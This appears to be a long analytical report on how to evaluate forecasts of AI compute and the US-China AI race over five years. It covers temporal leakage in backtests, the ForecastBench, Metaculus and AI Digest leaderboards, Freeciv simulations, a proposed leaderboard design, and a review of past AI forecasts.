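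The worst problem is that the forecaster may already know the outcome. This is especially hard to prevent when the forecaster is a language model trained on text from after the start date. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work, because models can't consistently tell which of their knowledge is too recent. Search engines also let later information through. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to pages from January through September 2024 and got one, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October.

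The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test that includes only resolved questions, the answer must be no. Similarly, if a 2026 test includes only resolved questions and asks whether a Chinese developer will take the lead before 2035, the answer must be yes. Testers can avoid this by using only questions that were certain to resolve by the test date, whatever the outcome.

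Even partial knowledge of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves it halfway to certainty, it answers 70% and scores 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), who derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, find that leakage does the most damage on outcomes that surprised people and got a lot of coverage. A sudden export ban or a breakthrough by a little-known laboratory would be this kind of outcome.

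The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison between older and newer questions for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so the data couldn't contain the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because they knew more about the period just after training ended than about later months. A better method is to compare the model with a second one whose training ended before any of the outcomes. If the first model's Brier score is 0.05 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the second model's is 0.04 better, leakage accounts for about 0.01. This works only if the two models' knowledge, apart from leakage, goes out of date in the same way.

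Forecasting with a formula avoids the problem of a model's memory, but the data may have changed since the forecast's starting date. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, as Paleka and colleagues note. AI data is likewise revised. In Epoch's later figures, the world's computing power at the end of 2024 is about a fifth below Dean's starting estimate, so a hindcast that starts from them uses information Dean didn't have. To avoid this, researchers need to save dated copies of their data.

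A researcher may also pick a method because it fits the past. If each of 20 useless methods has a 10% chance of doing well in a hindcast, and their results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do well. Choosing the method on early periods and testing it once on a later period helps, but the researcher still knows roughly what happened in both. A hindcast that covers only today's leading developers also leaves out companies that failed, so it will make rapid growth look easier to predict than it was.

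A hindcast can't test a method on conditions that haven't occurred. AI training compute has grown quickly since 2010, so methods that always predict rapid growth score highly in hindcasts, whether or not they would forecast well if investment collapsed.

### Consistency checks

Some mistakes are visible without any outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks that in each year China hasn't yet taken the lead, there is a 10% chance that it will. The chance that it does so within five years is

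1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%.

An answer of 50% would suggest that she added up the annual chances, and 10% that she ignored the longer period. Her conditional forecasts must also be consistent with her overall forecast. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that export controls tighten, a 40% chance of a one-year US lead if they do, and a 10% chance of that lead if they don't. She should then give the lead a 25% chance overall.

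Real forecasters do only moderately well on such checks. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the chances that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 of nuclear proliferation over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 also of border changes. On average, the 10- and 25-year answers were 8 percentage points away from what the 5-year answers implied under the constant-risk formula. The specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the formula and were also more accurate than the other forecasters on that topic. But risks can change over time, so a departure from the formula isn't always a mistake.

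Consistency checks can find careless forecasts early, but they can't identify the best one. For example, a forecaster who gives China no chance of ever leading would pass them.

### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a way to reward forecasters when the outcome isn't known yet or never will be. An organiser divides people with good track records into two separate teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to work out the truth themselves.

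The researchers tested a version of the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of June 2021. They paid one group for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a control group that nobody would score its forecasts. The table shows the median error in each group, where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better.

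| Group | Error of the single best guess | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

When forecasters tried to match the superforecasters instead of trying to be accurate, their best guesses were just as good, but their full ranges were slightly worse. However, the forecasts were for less than a month ahead, on topics where superforecasters are reliable. If the best forecasters all underestimate how quickly China's computing power will grow, someone who notices and is scored on matching them will do best by repeating their mistake.

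Private information causes a similar problem. An employee who knows about an unannounced chip order has no reason to use it if the other team is unlikely to know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help with an obscure news article, but hardly at all with a company secret. Forecasters might also collude, or settle on whatever answer a quick search brings up.

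The method is most useful for questions that can never resolve, such as what would have happened under a policy a government rejected. Karger and colleagues used it to rank 13 possible COVID-19 policies, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later applied the same idea to very long-range questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such measures should supplement ordinary accuracy scores. Five-year questions about compute will eventually resolve, so an organiser can use both and see in 2032 how well they agree.

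### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them was missing or contradictory. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for comparison. Nobody connected with the best-known studies seems to have checked the forecasts afterwards, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

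The study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids most of these problems. It covers 13 forecasters from 1988 and 34 from 1997. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better, alongside the score for always forecasting no change.

| Topic | Years ahead | No change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
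| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors generally grew with the horizon, but forecasters still beat the no-change baseline after 25 years. On proliferation, the specialists' skill relative to that baseline was higher after 10 years (0.7) than after 5 (about zero). Hardly anything had changed in the first five years, so there was little to predict. A five-year test of whether China overtakes the United States could have the same problem, because if it doesn't, a forecaster who never considered the possibility will get a perfect score.

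This is weak evidence about AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The sample included only 15 proliferation specialists, who spent about a minute on each country, and the results depend heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea. The findings may apply best to questions whose answers rarely change, such as which country has the most computing power. They are much less informative about how large that country's total will be.

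### Rerunning history in Freeciv

Each real-world forecast has only one outcome, so the Forecasting Research Institute also tests forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* where rival societies build cities, develop technology and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger give AI models a report on each civilisation's history and its state at turn 60 of a computer-played game. The models forecast things like the number of cities or the size of a treasury 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers already have the rest of the game, so they can score long-range forecasts immediately, and no model has seen the outcome in its training data.

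The average error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose much less, from 0.205 to 0.264, and was worst at 150 turns.

Researchers can also use the game to study cause and effect. Suppose forecasters say that China's share of compute will probably be higher if the United States tightens export controls. They might think that controls backfire, or that the United States will tighten them only if China is catching up. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that Freeciv avoids this ambiguity because researchers can load a saved game and change only one thing. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one test and added 500 gold to its treasury in another. They have also proposed replaying the same position many times to estimate the true probability of each outcome, but have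 not yet done so.

The results support only cautious conclusions. Across 30 AI models, the rank correlation between yes-or-no scores in Freeciv and scores on ForecastBench's real-world questions was 0.43. Freeciv scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, with the ECI, so the link to real-world forecasting may largely reflect general ability. The thousands of questions come from only 11 games, so they are far from independent. In a small trial, ten people's combined forecasts were about as good as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, so there isn't yet a useful human comparison.

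For AI races, the most important limit is that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas real governments and companies change their strategies in response to rivals and sometimes to forecasts. There is also no way to convert game turns into real years. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a similar Freeciv benchmark, warns that its results don't validate policy recommendations for human societies. The game is better suited to finding weaknesses in a forecasting method than to showing that the method will work on export controls.

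### Does early accuracy predict later accuracy?

The superforecasters' record can't settle this. Most forecasts in Tetlock's best-known tournament project had horizons of one to six months, as Muehlhauser points out.

Tetlock and colleagues found some evidence that forecasters who do well early stay ahead. The proliferation specialists were more accurate than the others after 5 years, and their lead was larger after 10 and 25. But the questions were cumulative, which exaggerates the link between early and later accuracy. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 settled the 5-, 10- and 25-year questions from 1997, so anyone who had expected them did well on all three. A single event could also have reversed the ranking on a question. The specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the others did, so if one had broken out by 2007, they would have had the worse score on that question, 0.85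 against 0.73.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports more worrying evidence about how AI models forecast growth that might suddenly stop. In Freeciv, models with higher ECI scores made better numerical forecasts 30 turns ahead (rank correlation 0.67) but worse ones 210 turns ahead (−0.42). Forecasts of pre-vaccine measles outbreaks in America showed the same reversal as the horizon lengthened from 2 weeks to 20. The more capable models raised the top of their ranges to follow rapid growth, then missed badly when the growth ended. On data with linear growth and similar crashes, the more capable models still made better forecasts.

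Noting that growth might end didn't always improve a forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but followed the trend anyway. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, however, and influenza forecasts never showed it. The pattern may also depend partly on the scoring. The researchers generally scored errors on the raw scale, which penalises overestimates of growth most heavily, and the pattern disappeared when they scored yes-or-no forecasts.

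AI computing power also combines compounding growth with a possible crash. If the investment boom continues through 2028, the forecasters who extrapolate it most confidently will probably lead the early rankings, but their scores will also fall the most if it ends before 2031. An organiser can check for this risk now by looking at how much probability each forecaster gives to a slump.

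## Public leaderboards for forecasters

To learn whether people who forecast AI well over one year also do so over five, someone has to collect many forecasts of the same quantities, keep them unchanged and score them as the years pass. Several public rankings do part of this, the most relevant being ForecastBench, the tournaments on Metaculus, and a yearly survey by the website AI Digest.

### ForecastBench

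The Forecasting Research Institute started ForecastBench in 2024 to compare AI forecasters with people. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from public records of things like armed conflicts, interest rates and share prices. The rest are *market questions* from four forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

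Each dataset question in *ForecastBench* has up to eight deadlines, from 7 days to 10 years away, including one at five years. The first round was in July 2024, so the first five-year forecasts will resolve in July 2029. They won't reveal much about AI races, because none of the five data sources tracks AI capability or computing power. Market questions can be about AI, but ForecastBench picks them at random, and the platforms set their deadlines.

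Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so their average scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose forecaster A has Brier scores (where lower is better) of 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while B has 0.15 on question 2 and 0.25 on question 3. A has the better average, 0.15 against 0.20, but B did better by 0.05 on question 2, the only one both answered. For dataset questions, ForecastBench assumes that each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question's difficulty, and finds the numbers that fit best. In this example, B comes out ahead by 0.05 because the fit attributes B's high score on question 3 to the question's difficulty.

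Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that comparing forecasters works less well when they share few questions. The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, and share no questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so the two can be compared only through other models that answered some of the same questions as each.

For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017.

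Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted its scores into a *Brier Index*. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and answering 50% to everything scores 50%. Kučinskas and colleagues described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it rewards exaggeration, as does scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error. The conversion doesn't change the rankings, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

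The index is also hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the fall to a step in which ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to every score. That average had risen by 37%. On a five-year leaderboard, readers could easily mistake this kind of drift for a loss of skill.

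### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting systems ("bots") compete over about four months. Ten of the site's best human forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, the bots were scored on 297 questions and the Pros on 99, on subjects from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

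Metaculus compares the median bot forecast with the median Pro forecast on yes-or-no questions using the score

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, which means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability. By summer 2026 the bots' average was −0.26, a difference of about 0.3%, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. This is far too small to show that the Pros were really better. These figures are for a team of the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks using other questions. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so adding weak forecasters to an average can make it much worse.

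People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which lasts four months and rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible. Its summer 2026 questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, according to the Hindustan Times. Such restrictions would affect the supply of computing power, but a forecaster could answer the question well without being able to predict who will own the chips in 2031.

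### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey, which it runs with the AI Futures Project, is entirely about AI. In the 2025 edition, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. They weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

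| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
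| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where some entrants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. On average, the 80% ranges contained the result 77% of the time, which is good calibration, though only about a third of entrants gave usable ranges. The OSWorld figure may be out of date, because Epoch raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

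The median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies were at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, 1.36 times the starting figure. The rest came from expecting revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected start, which added a further factor of 1.4. Even people who are unusually optimistic about AI capabilities can badly underestimate the industry's growth. This matters for forecasts of compute because revenue helps to pay for chips.

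Entrants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are weak evidence of skill. The fourth area was persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could resolve that question.

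The 2025 survey had no questions about computing power or how far one developer or country was ahead of another. The 2026 edition covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, with all forecasts for the end of the year.

### Why entry dates matter

The 2025 survey was already open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%, and people who entered later could use this news. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among entries made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made after it.

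The o3 news may also have affected the rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who had entered before o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The top 41 therefore included 33 late entrants. Late entrants made up 67% of the field, so they would have taken about 27 of those places if entry date had made no difference. The gap suggests that entering late helped but doesn't prove it, since better forecasters may have happened to enter late.

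Comparing each forecast with a baseline from the day it was made removes much of the advantage of forecasting later. Suppose one person predicted 28% on FrontierMath before o3 and another predicted 45% after it. Their errors were 12.7 and 4.3 percentage points, so the second looks three times as accurate. But a forecast of no change would have missed by 38.7 points before o3 and by 16.7 after it. Measured against those baselines, their skill scores are nearly the same, at 0.67 and 0.74. The correction isn't perfect, because a single new result can also change how fast progress seems to be going. Setting the same deadline for all forecasters is simpler and fairer.

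### What the rankings leave out

| Ranking | Horizon | Capability leads | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 7 days to 10 years | Only if a market question happens to cover them | Only if a market question happens to cover it |
| FutureEval | Up to about 4 months | Some questions on AI | Some questions on AI |
| Metaculus Cup | Up to 4 months | No regular questions | Occasional related questions |
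| AI Digest survey | About 1 year | Best scores only, with no comparison of developers | None |

None of these rankings regularly tests forecasts of both AI races and computing power five years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about 2030, including when AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). But that covers AI capability in general, not who leads.

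The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, publicly grades its own one-year predictions. Of ten it made in 2025, it counted two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. When half of the predictions are partly right, the score depends heavily on how generous the grader is. These grades also don't reward good probabilities.

### AI systems against skilled humans

In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. That September, bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup. The winning bot's creator had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on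 it.

This happened sooner than the trend suggested. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended a straight line through the models' scores and projected that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026. A later version of the projection gave March 2027, or May 2027 using the Brier Index. Those two dates were based on the same scores and differed only because the straight line was drawn on a different scale.

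But the evidence for parity is weaker than it may sound, because a result that can't distinguish two forecasters also fits a moderate difference between them. In the ForecastBench test, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. If these systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters, differences at least that large would be common.

Another problem, which Dominus raises, is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Copying that price would have scored a Brier Index of about 71 on these questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better after correcting for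 the number of tests. Most AI forecasters on the list have therefore not shown that they add any information to the market price.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that few of ForecastBench's long-range questions have resolved. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the resolved questions are mostly short-range and skewed towards dataset questions, where AI can use plenty of past data. According to ForecastBench's calendar, its first three-year dataset forecasts won't resolve until July 2027, so the results to date don't measure how well AI systems forecast such data five years ahead.

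Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also complains that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with people who mostly worked alone in 2024, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in humans staying ahead, but the criticism is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results partly address the criticism, because the Pros competed at the same time as the bots and could discuss the questions, yet still led by only a tiny margin. On short questions, the best AI systems are probably about as good as skilled humans, and much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

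### AI systems forecasting AI

AI progress seems unusually hard for both human and AI forecasters to predict. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One miss on a 5% forecast proves little, but Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and also found that they underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off.

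The habits that help forecasters win ordinary tournaments may be part of the reason. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for its tournaments, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved as no, but bad advice for forecasting a quantity that triples every year.

In the Freeciv and measles tests described earlier, more capable models made the opposite mistake. They extrapolated rapid growth too far and failed to predict its end. An AI forecaster could underestimate AI while the boom lasts and overestimate it once the boom ends, and a short tournament would reveal only one of these errors.

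AI systems have also struggled with conditional questions, such as how a lead would change if export controls tightened. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. When Alexander wrote in November 2026, forecasters he consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best humans.

### What other fields have learned

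Epidemiologists have built something close to the leaderboard that AI forecasting needs. Dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in a shared format. The organisers published every forecast and added two of their own, a simple baseline and an *ensemble* that combined the teams' forecasts. The ensemble was more consistently accurate than almost any single team.

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions since the early 1980s, mostly on business and economic data. In the fourth competition, which used 100,000 data series, most of the top entries combined several methods. In the fifth, more than 5,000 teams forecast sales at Walmart stores, and only 7.5% beat the organisers' best simple benchmark. Without those benchmarks, a team in the top tenth would have looked impressive even if a standard formula did better.

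Both projects could score very many forecasts within weeks or months. A five-year leaderboard will have far fewer results and much more time for things to go wrong, so its organizers should copy the projects' common format, public archive, baselines and ensemble, but they can't expect to identify the best forecaster as quickly.

### A five-year leaderboard

The leaderboard could open a new round every January and close it at the end of the month. In the first round, which would close on 31 January 2027, everyone would forecast these quantities for the fourth quarter of each year from 2027 to 2031:

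| Quantity | Main source | How to score it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing power | Epoch's chip sales data | CRPS on the logarithmic scale | Recent growth continues |
| Shares owned by each hyperscaler, Chinese companies and everyone else | Epoch's chip ownership data | Energy score | Shares stay the same |
| Computing power each leading developer uses, relative to OpenAI | Epoch's chip user data | CRPS on the logarithm of the ratio | Ratios stay the same |
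| US lead over China, in months | ECI | CRPS in months | Lead stays the same |
| Developer of the best public model | ECI | Logarithmic score | How often each developer led over the past two years |

The organiser should publish separate rankings for compute and for capability leads, because someone who understands chip supply may know little about AI research. The baseline for the last question needs to give newcomers a small probability, or it would get an infinite penalty if a newcomer won.

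All five main sources come from Epoch AI, so from the start entrants should also forecast figures from a second source for each ranking, such as chip designers' reported data-centre revenue for compute and CAISI's test results for the US-China lead. For every source, the organiser would use the figure published on the following 30 June and save a copy. Later revisions wouldn't count, which avoids the problem the AI Digest survey had with OSWorld.

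Entrants would submit a fixed set of quantiles for each amount, as in the epidemic hubs, and a sample of possible outcomes for the ownership shares. The organiser would keep all forecasts secret until the deadline, then publish them and store a copy with an independent archive. After that, nobody could change or withdraw them.

The leaderboard would rank the baselines alongside the forecasters, giving each baseline forecast ranges as wide as its past errors justify. It would also rank the median of all entries and, where a prediction market exists, the market's forecast. Readers could then see who beat the trend, the median and the market.

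The leaderboard should let people update their forecasts as they learn more over the five years. Each January they could submit new forecasts for the remaining years, but their original forecasts would stay in place and be scored separately. One ranking would use only the original forecasts and show who forecast best five years ahead. Another would average each person's forecasts over the whole period, as the Metaculus Cup does, and show who kept up best with events. Combining the two rankings would let someone offset a bad forecast made in 2027 with an easy one made in January 2031.

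If an entrant skips a question, the organiser could fill the gap with the baseline forecast, which has a skill score of zero. ForecastBench similarly fills missing market forecasts with the crowd's forecast. The organiser should use the baseline as it stood at the deadline, not a later one that reflects new information. To stop people from answering only their favourite question, the main ranking could require forecasts for at least four of the five quantities, for every year. Entrants who don't meet this requirement could still be compared with others on the questions both answered, as researchers did with teams in the US COVID-19 hub.

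Yearly results would have a separate column for scores at each horizon, from one to five years ahead. A forecaster who leads after 2027 would rank first in the one-year column, and the other four would be blank. There would be no overall rank. The first five-year results would come in July 2032.

Even then, the ranking would be very uncertain. The organiser could repeatedly resample groups of questions with a common cause, rank everyone each time, and publish each entrant's range of ranks. "3rd, with a 90% range from 1st to 40th" is much more informative than "3rd". But resampling one round can't show how the ranking would have changed if the AI boom had gone differently, because every question in the round covers the same five years.

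More rounds add information slowly because they overlap. Suppose the gap between two forecasters' scores depends on five independent yearly surprises. Rounds starting a year apart share four of them, so their results have a correlation of 0.8. Five yearly rounds would give only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the last wouldn't finish until the end of 2035. The leaderboard could show which forecasters are clearly worse than the baselines long before it could reliably show which one is best.

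### Gaming, luck and dropout

When an answer had to be a whole number, some entrants in Metaculus tournaments found they could raise their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which took no forecasting skill. The CRPS would give them hardly any benefit for this. Teams may also submit many forecasts in the hope that one does well. Superforecasters raised this concern about ForecastBench in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Each team should therefore name one main entry before the deadline, and only that entry should count towards the ranking.

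Sharing prize money in proportion to skill, much as the Metaculus Cup does with points, gives forecasters less reason to gamble for first place. Employees of AI companies should disclose where they work, since they may know about unreleased models or chip orders. People who resolve questions shouldn't compete for prizes or leaderboard places. Lifland, who made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method for the 2025 AI Digest survey, kept his name off its leaderboard.

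None of these rules prevents someone from winning by luck. Suppose 100 people enter, differences in skill give their scores a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck adds a standard deviation of 0.05. The winner will typically score about 0.15 better than average, but only about 0.04 of that will be skill. The organiser can publish this estimate of skill next to the raw score, and call someone a proven forecaster only if they do well in more than one round.

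Dropout is a limited problem because entrants submit all five years of forecasts at the start. Someone who loses interest in 2028 still gets a score in 2032, and entrants can't remove a bad result from the record by leaving. But the ranking of updated forecasts depends on people staying involved, so part of the prize money should go to yearly results. If entrants stop updating, the organiser can keep using their last forecast.

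A five-year score for an AI forecaster will describe an obsolete system, because nobody will be using a 2027 model in 2032. Developers could enter the same method every year with their newest model, which would at least show whether the method tends to work. Keeping some old models running on the same questions would also help show whether better scores come from better methods or better models.

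### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prominent forecast could affect what it predicts. If the leaderboard's median forecast showed China catching up by 2031, the US government might tighten export controls and prevent it. The forecasters would then score badly because the government had acted on their forecast. A forecast that a company will dominate could attract investors and so help the company dominate.

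Keeping the forecasts secret for five years would avoid most of this, but then the people who need them couldn't use them. A better option is to add a few conditional questions, such as what China's share of computing power will be if the United States restricts a named class of chips by the end of 2028, and what it will be if it doesn't. Entrants would also estimate the probability of each policy. If the government acts, the organiser can score the forecasts for that case, so nobody loses points because a warning changed the policy.

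This is only a partial solution, because forecasts can influence investors and companies in ways that no question anticipates. The effect is probably small for the world's total computing power, which depends on thousands of orders and construction projects. It could be larger for the US-China lead, where a few officials can change the rules quickly. The organiser should record major policy changes during each round and publish them alongside the scores, without adjusting the scores.

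## The track record of forecasts of AI capability and national leads

A few well-known forecasts of AI progress from 2016 to 2021 are now old enough to check. Most give dates or a story without probabilities, so we can judge whether they were right but can't score them with a proper scoring rule. An old forecast may also have looked only a short way ahead. One made in 2021 about June 2022 is five years old, but it tests only how well people forecast one year ahead.

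### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay describes AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed how the predictions turned out with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the errors with dates.

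| Prediction | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers the cost | 2023 | 2023 |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It continued |
| AI propaganda surges, and political groups split into separate online worlds | 2024–2026 | Mostly didn't happen |
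| AI beats people at the negotiation game Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI assistants become useful | 2026 | 2026 |

The essay was most impressive on the order of technical steps. Kokotajlo expected chatbots first, then models that write "notes to self" before answering, then groups of AI agents that check each other's work. Reasoning models and agents arrived in roughly that order and close to his dates. He did worse on hardware, where he expected companies to build new chip factories faster than they did and AI to speed up chip design. He told Collier that these predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were.

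The graders aren't neutral. Kokotajlo was assessing his own work, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*. A more serious problem is that people pay attention to the 2021 essay because it turned out well. If 100 people had each written a detailed story that year, and each story had a 5% chance of matching events this closely, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would match. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. The essay is good evidence that someone could foresee the main developments five years ahead, but weaker evidence that readers in 2021 could have known whom to believe.

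### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model can be scored on its inputs but not on its main output, the date of AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch's data and projections. The first forecast in this table is the third forecast divided by the second.

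| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate | Error after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | About 4-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 1.3-fold | 3-fold | About 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | About 230-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of company spending and the price of computing power were close, at a time when few people expected the data-centre boom. Her compute forecast was somewhat too low because she left out the lengthening of training runs. Most of her error came from her forecast of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had halved about every 16 months (a 1.7-fold gain each year). Cotra assumed slower progress for more general AI, where researchers couldn't aim at a single well-defined test.

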